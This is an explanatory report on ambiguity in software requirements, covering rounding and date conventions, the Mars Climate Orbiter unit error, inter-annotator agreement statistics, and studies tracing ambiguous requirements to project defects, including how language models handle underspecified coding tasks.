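| "Accept files up to 5 MB" | stop at 5,000,000 or 5,242,880 bytes | lexical |
| "Round to the nearest whole number" | turn 2.5 into 3 or 2 | general |
| "Return the most frequent letter" | return "a" or "b" for "abba" | general |
| "Print yes or no" | print "yes", "Yes" or "YES" | general |
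| "Return the mean" | return 0, nothing or an error for an empty list | incomplete |
| "Renew after one month" | renew a contract of 31 January 2026 on 28 February, 2 March or 3 March | lexical and incomplete |
| "Delete item 3" | delete C or D from the list A, B, C, D | depends on a convention |
| "Deliver on 03/04/2026" | deliver on 3 April or 4 March | depends on a convention |

"Megabyte" is lexically ambiguous because it has two established meanings, 1,000 × 1,000 bytes (decimal) and 1,024 × 1,024 bytes (binary). The decimal and binary meanings differ by 2.4% for a kilobyte and 10% for a terabyte, so a disk sold as 1 TB appears as 931 GB in Windows.

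"Round to the nearest whole number" has only one meaning, but it doesn't determine the result for 2.5, which is equally near to 2 and 3. Many people learn at school to round halves up, while Python's `round` function rounds them to the nearest even number. The numbers 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 add up to 8. If a program rounds each one before adding, the total is 10 when halves round up and 8 when they round to even numbers. The requirement is harmlessly general if the customer accepts either total, and underspecified if an accountant accepts only one.

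Ties are also a general problem, and they are common in programming contests. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems had several valid outputs for one input and needed a "special judge", a program that checks whether an answer is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one. Other benchmarks avoid such judges. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded every problem that required one. *BenchEvolver* (2026) instructs the model that writes its problems to state the exact tie-breaking rule, and forbids phrases such as "any valid answer is accepted". An explicit rule makes testing easy, but it adds a requirement that a real customer might not care about.

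Spaces and capital letters work the same way. If the statement fixes the output format, as contest statements usually do, printing "YES" instead of "Yes" is a mistake, and *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) classifies it as one. Hidden tests can also require particular spacing or function names that the statement doesn't specify, and so reject a program that meets every stated requirement.

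The empty list is a case of incompleteness, since dividing a total of 0 by 0 items gives no mean. "One month after 31 January" is lexically ambiguous, because "month" can mean 30 days, which gives 2 March, or the same date in the next month. Under the second meaning, the requirement does not define a date, because there is no 31 February. Some programs fall back to 28 February, and others count three days past it to 3 March. Repeating the step can make the difference permanent, because a contract that moves from 31 January to 28 February may then renew on 28 March instead of 31 March. Only seven dates in an ordinary year have no counterpart in the next month, so a test with one random date would miss the problem about 98% of the time.

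### Conventions that only one community knows

A customer who counts from 1 takes "Delete item 3" to mean the third item, but a programmer whose language counts from 0 may take it to mean the fourth. Each sees only one meaning. The closest type in the Handbook's tree is system-domain ambiguity, which also covers whether bits are counted from the left or the right.

American readers usually take 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while most Europeans take it as 3 April. This ambiguity is best described as pragmatic because the reading depends on what the reader knows. A date is ambiguous only when the day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or less, which is true of 132 dates a year, or 36%. A test that uses only 25 December will not reveal the problem.

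A time without a time zone is general, just as "average" is general about its samples. Willison's *Handling Timezones in Python*, citing a talk by Benjamin Zagorsky, warns that such a time could refer to moments spread over 26 hours, because time zones range from 12 hours behind UTC to 14 hours ahead. People in one office can resolve this by assuming the local time zone.

Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects and found that time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor. Experienced programmers had often misunderstood default conventions that the date library's developers took for granted. The study doesn't show how many of the bugs began with an unclear requirement.

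### Sixteen programs from one task

Each small choice that a requirement leaves open multiplies the number of possible readings. Suppose a task reads, "From a list of scores, take those between 10 and 20. Return their mean, rounded to a whole number, and the position of the highest one in the original list." The table lists four choices this task leaves open and, for each, an input for which its two options give different results.

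| Choice | Scores | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do 10 and 20 count as "between"? | 10, 16 | mean 13 | mean 16 |
| Which way does a half go? | 12, 13 | mean 13 | mean 12 |
| Does the list start at 0 or 1? | 12, 14 | position 1 | position 2 |
| Which of two equal scores counts? | 14, 12, 14 | the first | the last |

The four choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different programs fit the task. Only one passes hidden tests that contain all four inputs. A programmer who tossed a coin for each choice would pass one time in 16. If the tests contained no halves and no ties, four of the 16 programs would pass.

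Programmers do much better than guessing because most people include both endpoints in "between 10 and 20", and most test writers do too. If a programmer has an independent 90% chance of matching the tester on each of the four choices, the chance of passing is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is about ten times the chance from guessing, but the programmer still fails about a third of the time.

The choices aren't independent either. A Python programmer who relies on built-in functions will count from 0, round 12.5 to 12, and find the first of two equal scores. If the test writer did the same, three of the four choices will match. Somebody who works in spreadsheets would probably count from 1 and round 12.5 to 13, getting two of the four wrong. A project can remove the guesswork with a short list of conventions for the whole document, which is one of Berry and colleagues' general remedies. For example,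 the list could state that ranges include their endpoints and that halves round up.

A worked example in the task also helps. An example with the scores 10 and 16 shows whether endpoints count and where the list starts, which leaves four of the 16 programs. If all four inputs appear as examples, only one program remains.

Language models don't choose at random either. If a model made just one choice by coin toss, ten programs would all agree only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) asked each of three models for ten programs per task, using deliberately flawed versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. All ten programs gave the same results on the benchmark's tests for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

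Such consistency helps only when the model's usual interpretation matches the tests. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest whole number. For the list "a", 3, 4.5, the programs would return 4.5 instead of 3. In 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong.

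Richter and Papadakis think that worked examples partly make up for unclear text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt success rate fell by 36 percentage points on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, but by only 5 and 2 points on flawed versions of two benchmarks that include examples. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is only modest evidence. Models don't always follow examples. One task in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) was to delete duplicate connections. The example showed that every copy should be removed, but every program the model wrote kept the first one.

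### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

A missing unit can also make a requirement ambiguous. According to *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), most real scientific programs document their units incompletely or not at all.

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, disappeared in September 1999 as it began to enter Mars orbit. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* reported that the navigation team worked in metric units while Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied data in English units. It sounds as if the two teams understood one instruction differently.

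NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a unit mismatch between two programs. The spacecraft often fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by duration) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 pound-seconds equals 44.5 newton-seconds. The navigation software would have treated it as 10 newton-seconds.

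These errors added up over the nine-month journey, partly because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass Mars at a height of 226 kilometres. Later calculations put the height at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80.

The loss therefore resulted from a breach of a clear requirement. "Newton-seconds" has one meaning, the navigators relied on it, and the spacecraft's own software used metric units correctly. If the specification had asked only for "the impulse of each firing", it would have been underspecified, and output in either unit would have complied.

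Testing the software against the specification might have saved the spacecraft, though an inspection for ambiguous wording would not have. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. The navigators also noticed strange data within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, but they discussed it by e-mail instead of filing a formal report.

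### Counting defects in interface documents

The Orbiter's specification was an interface document, which tells separate teams how their programs should exchange data. RFCs serve a similar purpose for Internet protocols. *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025) compares RFCs with programs that implement them. Of the 34 genuine differences found, 32 were programming mistakes and only two came from the RFCs. But this kind of comparison is best at finding places where a program contradicts the text, and it easily misses cases the text doesn't cover.

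Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for those cases in the standards for 5G mobile networks. They treated each protocol as a set of states and messages, and had a language model search for valid messages whose effect the standard doesn't determine. They call it a gap when the text gives no rule and a fork when it permits several incompatible outcomes. In this report's terms, a gap is incompleteness, and a fork is ambiguity or generality.

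The search covered 36 procedures and produced 197 findings, of which two experts accepted 185. In tests, 60 findings made two independent implementations behave differently. For example, when a command to release a phone's data sessions contained one outdated session number, one program released a single session and the other cut the phone's whole connection. These counts show that gaps and forks are common in new standards, but they don't measure how often these cause failures on real networks, because the researchers were searching for them.

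Older standards have the same problem. Dang and colleagues found that the rules for the internet's domain name system don't specify how much to increase a zone's serial number after an update. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a security study of the system that checks which networks may announce which internet addresses, found that programmers make their own assumptions when an RFC doesn't cover a case.

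*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for language models, contains 690 ambiguities across 419 tasks, most often in terminology and output format. Annotators created these ambiguities from complete contest problems, so the counts reflect what they chose to obscure. Omissions can also be unintentional. When models wrote the problem statements for *AutoCodeBench* (2025), they often left out key information, such as the function name that the tests use.

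Graders can make the opposite mistake of requiring an answer the client never gave. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests whether coding agents clarify incomplete client requirements, tells its automatic judge to check endpoints, empty and missing values, and defaults, but not to require a boundary that the authoritative materials don't establish.

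## Whether people agree on the type of an ambiguity

Counts of each type of ambiguity can be trusted only if different people label the same text the same way. If one trained reader finds nine lexical ambiguities and five semantic ones in a set of requirements, and another finds five and nine, the counts depend on the reader as much as on the requirements and cannot show which type is more common.

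### How to measure agreement

The percentage of items that two people label the same way is a misleading measure, because people also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of each label at random. In this invented example, Mia and Leo check 100 requirements and answer two questions about each.

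| | Is it ambiguous at all? | Does it contain a semantic ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 1 |
| Only Mia says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only Leo says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Both say no | 60 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.16 |

For the first question, each person says yes to 30 of the 100 requirements, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. They agree more often on the second question, but kappa is much lower.

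Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs when one answer is rare. The annotators in *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021) agreed on more than 90% of sentences for two of their categories, but the kappa values suggested almost no agreement or only a fair amount. *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021) therefore recommends also reporting the percentage of agreement and a measure such as Gwet's AC1, which stays close to that percentage when one answer is rare. For the second question above, AC1 would be 0.91. But the low kappa matters more to anyone who wants to count semantic ambiguities, because Mia and Leo marked nine requirements between them and agreed on only one.

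Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for more than two people, with *P*ₒ as the average share of pairs who agree. If three people label a sentence lexical, lexical and vague, one pair in three agrees. The intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numbers, such as counts. It is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the items rather than from the people rating them.

Researchers label the same kappa values differently. *Detecting Requirements Defects with NLP Patterns*, by Ferrari, Gori and colleagues, calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) calls everything above 0.6 almost perfect, so it is safer to compare the numbers than the labels.

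### Seventeen students and one regulation

Massey and colleagues tested their six types on volunteers from a graduate course on privacy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In one class, the students learned the types from examples and watched the researchers work through a paragraph of a health privacy regulation. In the next, they had 50 minutes to look for ambiguities in 23 paragraphs (104 lines) of the certification rules for electronic health record software. For each paragraph, they wrote the line numbers of any ambiguities next to the matching type and circled those that seemed intentional. They could also choose "other" or "none". They then said whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with the paragraph.

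Eighteen students took part, and the researchers excluded one who had finished only five paragraphs. The other 17 found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, or about one for every three lines. Nine described themselves as more interested in building software, and eight as more interested in business or legal compliance. Massey and colleagues call the two groups technologists and policy analysts.

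| Type | Average, all 17 | Technologists | Policy analysts | Variance ÷ average, all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 9.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Incompleteness | 9.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Referential | 6.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Syntactic | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Lexical | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Semantic | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Other | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The last column shows how much the students' counts differed, adjusted because large counts vary more than small ones. The value would be about 1 if all the students had been equally likely to notice each ambiguity.

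The intraclass correlation by type was 0.316, which Massey and colleagues consider fair agreement and an encouraging result. But the figure measures agreement on how many ambiguities of each type students found. The published averages and standard deviations give about 0.31 if the data are each student's seven totals for the whole text. The correlation therefore shows that most students found more vagueness than semantic ambiguity, but two students could each report ten vague lines with none in common.

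The students hardly agreed on the simpler question of whether a paragraph was unambiguous (Fleiss' kappa 0.0446). All of them found an ambiguity in the paragraph on laboratory tests, and all but one in the opening paragraph, but they were divided over the other 21. Their agreement on whether engineers could implement a paragraph was indistinguishable from chance (kappa 0.0052). They answered yes in 216 of 299 cases, and people answering yes at random at that rate would agree about 60% of the time. The policy analysts agreed slightly less than chance would predict (kappa −0.124).

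The two groups found almost the same number of ambiguities on average, 33.6 and 33.5, but labelled them differently. Policy analysts reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as technologists, and technologists reported 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. Massey and colleagues suggest that this reflects the groups' training, because software engineers learn to look for missing information, while lexical ambiguity is more familiar from grammar and writing. This explanation is plausible, but both differences are less than twice their standard error, so with groups this small they could be due to chance.

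Agreement was even lower on which ambiguities were intentional (0.201 by type). It rose to 0.39 when incompleteness was excluded, because technologists judged an average of 3.2 omissions intentional and policy analysts only 0.1. However, 13 of the 17 students agreed that the ambiguity was intentional in one paragraph, which gives authorized users access to records "during an emergency" without defining an emergency.

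### Higher agreement in other studies

Other researchers have reported much higher agreement, usually on easier tasks. The closest comparison is *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025), which applied the Handbook's types to 50 feature requests from users of the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. The team practised on 15 requests and wrote guidelines. Two annotators, one trained in software engineering and the other in linguistics and cybersecurity, then worked separately and met weekly to clarify the guidelines.

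In the railway study by Ferrari, Gori and colleagues, an engineer at a signalling company wrote search patterns for ten kinds of defect, including unclear pronouns, risky uses of "and" and "or", vague terms and the passive voice. The engineer and a colleague then separately judged whether each fragment the patterns found in 1,866 requirements was a real defect. They did the same for the fragments found by a second tool, which searches for risky words.

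Two further studies concern requirements smells, wordings that may signal a problem, such as a passive verb. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023) used three trained annotators with experience in the field. For *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024), postgraduate students studied an international standard's definitions of smells and dictionaries of typical words. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), two graduates labelled gaps in descriptions of research ideas that someone has to turn into code.

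| Study | What people decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Massey and colleagues | whether a paragraph is unambiguous | 0.04 |
| Massey and colleagues | whether engineers can implement it | 0.01 |
| K C and colleagues | whether a request is ambiguous | 0.61 |
| K C and colleagues | whether a request is incomplete | 0.64 |
| Ferrari, Gori and colleagues | whether a marked fragment is a genuine defect | 0.82 and 0.79 |
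| *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* | which smells a requirement has | 0.89 |
| *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* | which smells a requirement has | 0.9 |
| *IdeaAMBIG* | whether an idea is ready to implement | 0.84 and 0.92 |
| *IdeaAMBIG* | which category a gap belongs to | 0.92 and 0.85 |

The high figures come from tasks that left people less to decide. The railway engineers didn't search for defects or choose a type, because patterns had already been used to find and classify the defects. Spotting a smell often only requires recognizing a word or a grammatical form. In *IdeaAMBIG*, two people agreed closely on categories of defect, but they had detailed guidelines and were reading about their own field. The second figure in each *IdeaAMBIG* row comes from texts that the researchers constructed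 for the purpose.

The feature requests are the best evidence for the Handbook's types, but K C and colleagues give no kappa for the individual types. After settling their differences, the annotators counted 22 requests as ambiguous. Nine had a lexical ambiguity, eight a syntactic one, six a pragmatic one, five a semantic one and five a vague term. Some had more than one of these. If the annotators agreed only moderately on whether a request was ambiguous, a difference between nine and five could easily disappear with another pair of annotators.

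### Industrial labels and language models

Even when two people agree, a third may not. Before the railway study began, another engineer at the same company, who had ten years' experience and knew the project well, reviewed the 1,866 requirements. This engineer rejected only 5.81% of the requirements that the patterns marked, while the two engineers in the study found a genuine defect in 77.37% of them. Even if the two had also objected to every requirement that the third rejected, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts would be only about 0.04. The tasks differed somewhat, however, since the earlier engineer judged whether a requirement was acceptable and the later two looked for faulty wording.

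*Description and Comparative Analysis of QuRE* (Femmer, Houdek and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,111 requirements from Mercedes-Benz, each containing a weak word such as "adequate" or "long". The company's testers considered the word a defect in 633 of them. For example, they objected to "adequate information to driver" but not to a contractor's duty to provide "adequate test resources". Up to three experts negotiated the difficult cases, but Femmer and colleagues could not recover any record of how often the experts had disagreed. They also removed 33 entries on which the person labelling could not decide, so the remaining labels look more certain than the judgements were.

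Unterbusch and Vogelsang (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration*, tested whether a small language model from 2025 could learn the testers' standard. They used 1,266 of these requirements, half of them defective. Without examples, the model found 99.7% of the defects, but only 57% of its warnings were correct, compared with 50% if it had marked every requirement as defective. With 20 labelled examples and a short explanation of each, 68% of its warnings were correct and it still found 97% of the defects. So the testers' labels follow a local standard that a newcomer can partly learn. More examples hardly helped, perhaps because the testers were sometimes inconsistent or the model was weak.

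Other models also tend to flag ambiguity too often. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* tested models on clear requirements and ambiguous versions of them, and only about half of the models' warnings were correct. One model detected 100% of the semantic ambiguities, but mostly because it flagged requirements as ambiguous so readily, so its result isn't evidence that semantic ambiguity is easy to recognize.

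In *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found that giving models ten relevant examples improved their labels by an average of 20.2% on three industrial datasets. Eight experts rated the models' explanations 3.84 out of 5 on average. These ratings are weaker evidence of agreement than independent labels would be, because an expert can accept a sensible explanation of an ambiguity they would not have marked themselves.

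### Which types people agree on best

Most of these kappas cover several types together, so the evidence on individual types is indirect. People seem to agree most on problems with a visible sign, such as a pronoun that could refer to either of two nouns, "and" and "or" in one sentence, or a vague word from a list. In the regulation experiment, the students' counts varied least, relative to their size, for referential and syntactic ambiguity.

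People seem to agree least on problems that depend on what a reader knows. The same students' counts varied most for incompleteness and lexical ambiguity. Agreement on lexical ambiguity was also low in the experiments on near-synonyms in user stories and on words whose meaning changes between fields. On the feature requests, agreement was as good for incompleteness as for ambiguity, but there were only 50 requests, so each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

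Even for grammatical problems, these figures can overstate agreement. *TAPHSIR* (2022), which describes a tool for checking pronouns in requirements, uses the term "unacknowledged ambiguity" for cases where readers all find a requirement clear but interpret it differently. If both readers label such a requirement "clear", kappa counts this as agreement. Ezzini counted such cases together with the ambiguities that the annotators had recognized, which is the better practice.

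### Poor categories or different readers

Low agreement may mean that the categories are badly drawn, or that people noticed different problems in the same line. For example, the regulation requires software to end a session after "a predetermined time of inactivity". Massey and colleagues considered this incomplete, because it gives no purpose from which to work out the time, or perhaps vague, because "after" could mean immediately or some time later. Most students agreed, but one called it lexical, because "time" could mean a time of day, in which case the software would log everybody out when the clinic closes. These labels don't contradict each other, since they concern different problems. The experiment recorded only line numbers, so it couldn't distinguish people who disagreed about a problem from people who had noticed different ones.

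Poor categories can't be the whole explanation, because the students also disagreed about whether a paragraph was ambiguous at all, which doesn't require choosing a type.

Massey and colleagues argue that ambiguity, like humour, depends on the audience. In their view, no authority can declare a statement clear to somebody who finds it ambiguous, so there are no correct labels to score the students against. Disagreement then shows that some readers will have trouble with the text and others won't. The railway requirements fit this view, since the engineer who knew the project best objected to the fewest of them.

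The same sentence can be clear to one competent reader and ambiguous to another. But ambiguity is easier to argue about than humour. An expert can show a puzzled reader the definition that settles what a term means, and a sceptic can ask anyone who claims that a sentence is ambiguous for the second reading. A student who missed the reading of "time" as closing time would probably accept it as possible once somebody pointed it out.

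Much of the disagreement in the regulation experiment may come from missed ambiguities. The students had less than 30 seconds per line, and one of them reported 55 ambiguities in the first 11 paragraphs and none in the other 12. The students also found subtle ambiguities that the researchers had overlooked despite examining the text many times. If a text has 100 ambiguities and two readers each notice a random 33, they will have only about 11 in common, even if both would accept all 100 when shown them. Missed ambiguities would also help explain why the railway engineers, who judged fragments that a program had already found, agreed so much better.

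### How to label a corpus

If the categories cause the disagreement, the remedy is better guidelines and more practice. For *Automated Concern Extraction from Textual Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), six annotators labelled one set of requirements at a time, calculated kappa, discussed their differences and revised the guidelines until kappa passed 0.6. Their final kappas were 0.74 and 0.78, although they were labelling the parts of a system and how these interact, not ambiguities. In *Replication in Requirements Engineering*, Abualhaija, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) warn that other researchers who label new data without the original guidelines may get different results for that reason alone. They propose a 47-question form for recording how a study was done.

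A high kappa after such training shows that the annotators have learned the same rules, but the rules may still be poor, and another team may have learned different ones.

If readers really differ, making them agree on one label loses information, so the corpus should keep each person's label and background and report how many people found each requirement ambiguous. It should also keep entries that someone could not decide on. A company that wants to predict its own testers' objections needs labels from those testers, and the Mercedes-Benz experiment suggests that a few dozen may be enough to start.

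A corpus can serve both purposes if annotators write down their readings before they choose a type. Each annotator first states what the requirement means, as in Davis's test with ten readers. The others then judge whether each reading is reasonable, which separates readings they missed from readings they reject. Only then do annotators assign a type, using a written rule. Hall and Eiers similarly compared their model's repeated translations of requirements into logic. They found an average of 1.59 different translations per requirement before clarifying the wording and 1.00 afterwards, without assigning types.

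K C and colleagues asked their annotators to highlight the ambiguous words and write out the possible interpretations. One user of Signal's predecessor wanted to delete old contact keys and wrote, "Let us long press them". The annotators recorded that "them" could mean the keys or the user's friends, and labelled the ambiguity pragmatic. A developer who has both readings can ask the user which one they meant.

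## How often ambiguity causes defects in software projects

Many ambiguous requirements never cause defects in the finished software, because developers ask what the customer meant, guess correctly, or correct a wrong guess before anyone uses the program. The number of ambiguous requirements in a document therefore poorly predicts the number of defects. Few researchers have traced ambiguities from a requirements document to recorded defects, and most of their evidence comes from five projects.

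### A failed project with unclear requirements

In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010), de Bruijn and Dekkers studied a Dutch project to build a large data-processing system. The project began in December 2007 with an estimate of 10,000 working hours and used more than 40,000, or about 21 person-years. It was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

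The researchers tested 102 of the 279 requirements for ambiguity in three ways:

- Panel: two requirements engineers and a software engineer, all new to the project, each wrote down what every requirement meant and then compared answers. They agreed on 36 requirements, gave two interpretations of 41 and three of 25.
- Checklist: one of the researchers and another software engineer looked for the Handbook's linguistic types and found at least one in 82 requirements.
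- Parser: a program that analyses Dutch grammar found more than one structure for 94 requirements, with an average of 33 structures each.

The parser's result is not very useful because most of those structures would never occur to a reader. The panel's result is more striking. The panel used Davis's test with three readers instead of ten, and all three still interpreted about a quarter of the requirements differently from one another.

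The checklist reviewers found vagueness in 58 requirements, language errors in 32, coordination ambiguity in 11, scope ambiguity in 9 and attachment ambiguity in 8. Vagueness was also the most common type in Massey and colleagues' regulation experiment, but not in K C and colleagues' feature requests. The most common type apparently depends on the kind of document, and perhaps on who labels the ambiguities. The count of language errors is especially doubtful because two of these requirements had no verb, so nobody could tell whether they contained a language error or a scope ambiguity.

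The panel and the checklist reviewers hardly agreed on which requirements were ambiguous:

| | Checklist: clear | Checklist: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: clear | 9 | 28 |
| Panel: ambiguous | 10 | 55 |

The two groups agreed on 64 of the 102 requirements (63%), but chance alone would produce 59% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.10. The paper's text gives slightly different totals from its table (36 clear requirements for the panel and 20 for the checklist in the text, 37 and 19 in the table), but reconciling them would still leave kappa between about 0.09 and 0.14. The paper concludes that 91% of the requirements were ambiguous, but that figure includes every requirement that either group marked, and both groups marked only 54%.

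The groups disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Three people who work in IT may all understand a vague IT term the same way, so a panel can judge a requirement clear even though it counts as vague under a checklist. But the panel could also overlook an ambiguity. All three members took "difference percentages" in a table of old and new values to mean the percentage change. If a value rises from 80 to 100, the change is 25% of the old value and 20% of the new one, and the requirement doesn't specify which to show.

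### One issue in forty

The test team had reported 256 issues. De Bruijn and Dekkers kept the 109 that were blocking or urgent and concerned the software itself. They read all of them, picked out the five that looked most likely to result from ambiguity, and added 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if four conditions held:

1. The program satisfied the requirement.
2. The testers rejected it because they had a different but valid interpretation.
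3. The testers were not simply asking for another design where the contractor was free to choose.
4. A clearer requirement would have prevented the dispute.

| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Wrong implementation, as the contractor admitted | 27 |
| No requirement covered the point | 5 |
| Testers had overlooked an existing feature | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the issue | 3 |
| Testers wanted a new feature | 1 |
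| Ambiguity | 1 |

The one ambiguity was a vague requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The testers thought the programs took too long, and an engineer spent about 550 hours making them faster, about 2% of the project's 30,000-hour budget overrun. Even then, nobody knew how long a run would be acceptable.

De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 wrong implementations, the largest group in the table, and found no requirement behind nine of them. The contractor had accepted the testers' comments as reasonable. If the other 14 were similar, about 19 of the 27 concerned something the document didn't mention. Adding the five missing requirements and the new feature brings the total to about 25 of the 40 issues. Some of these were only suggestions for a better design, but missing information probably caused far more trouble than ambiguity did.

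The four conditions could also miss some ambiguities. If the contractor misread a requirement and then accepted the testers' reading, the issue would count as a wrong implementation. None of the 13 re-examined issues was of this kind, but nobody checked the other 14.

Still, the result is surprising, because the conditions made misunderstanding likely. The testers worked from the original document and had little contact with the developers, who had clarified it in workshops with the customer. De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest that the document's obvious faults made the developers cautious, and that a document with a better reputation might be more dangerous because nobody would question it.

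They also used the Handbook's rules to rewrite five requirements that both the panel and the checklist reviewers had found ambiguous, and the panel then agreed on four of them. The work took about half a day and increased the average length from 25 words to 46. At that rate, rewriting all 279 requirements would take about 28 working days, not counting the customer's checks. The rewrites also prescribed particular solutions where the customer had been willing to let the contractor choose.

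### Forty projects at a financial institution

Three years later, *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* examined a large financial institution in the Netherlands. Philippo and Heijstek wrote it with colleagues including Daniel Berry, the first author of the Ambiguity Handbook.

They first asked whether projects with more ambiguous requirements exceed their budgets more often. They could match requirements with budget records for 40 projects. A program marked suspicious words such as "appropriate" and "where necessary", and they divided the number of marks by the number of characters in the document. In one version of the analysis, the projects that stayed within budget had 0.021 marks per character, and those that exceeded it had 0.018. The other eight versions, which used different settings or slightly different sets of projects, also found more marks per character in the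 projects that stayed within budget. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.331).

This is weak evidence that ambiguity is harmless, because the measure is crude. A rate of 0.02 means a mark every 50 characters, or roughly every eight words, so the program was flagging ordinary prose. Budgets also depend on planning, staff and changes of mind, which could hide a modest effect of ambiguity in a sample of 40. The nine versions reuse the same projects, so they are not independent confirmations.

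The more informative second part of the study repeats the root-cause analysis on another project, which introduced a document management system and had 205 requirements. Two students reviewed the requirements for ambiguity. The published counts cover 128 of them, of which 50 (39%) were ambiguous. Philippo and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 of the 389 defects the testers had logged, applied the same four conditions, and attributed three to ambiguity, all of which seemed cheap to fix.

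One of the three defects came from a requirement for searchable PDF versions "of a native format", meaning the format of the original file. The developers made the system convert Word files, but the tester had expected it to convert every kind of file. The ambiguity is semantic because the word "a" allows both readings, as in "An office has a door". The developers later added Excel and PowerPoint, and changed the user manual to warn that the system doesn't convert other files. The defect stayed open for seven months.

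Three of the 100 sampled defects came from ambiguity. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, or between 3 and 33 of the 389.

To explain the result, Philippo and colleagues interviewed a portfolio manager, a business analyst, a requirements engineer and a software architect. Three of the four considered ambiguity a problem, while the analyst thought people could get around it easily. From the interviews, the researchers derived nine factors that affect the risk. Time pressure, office politics, cultural differences, formal procedures, more locations and larger teams increase it. Frequent contact with the customer, skilled staff and knowledge of the business reduce it. The list is plausible, but it is based on four interviews, and the study didn't measure any of the factors.

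### Ambiguities that nobody notices

Both studies sampled at random. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, objects that a random sample can easily miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. The objection is sound, because a sample of 100 would have had a 74% chance (289/389) of missing a single disastrous defect among the 389 in the document management project.

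Ribeiro therefore searched for "persistent" ambiguities, which people are generally unaware of and so won't raise in a meeting. The five kinds were a misplaced "only" or similar word, an unclear "this" or "they", omitted words after "than", an unclear "if so" or "if not", and plurals that could refer to a group or to each of its members. An example of the last kind is "Module A summarizes corporate, charity, non-profit, and personal tax laws", which could mean that the module produces one summary or four.

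Ribeiro searched every requirement in three specifications for words that can signal each kind of ambiguity. The table shows how often Ribeiro found them and how many were ambiguous in context.

| Kind | Signal words | Ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| "Only", "also", "even" and "just" | 150 | 1 |
| "This", "it", "they" and similar words | 576 | 11 |
| Omitted words after "than" or "from" | 81 | 0 |
| "If so" and "if not" | 4 | 0 |
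| Plurals, and words such as "all" and "each" | 1,462 | 6 |

Fewer than one signal word in 100 led to an ambiguity. On average there was one ambiguity per 15.38 pages, but the rate varied from one per 3.33 pages in the first project to one per 56 pages in the second.

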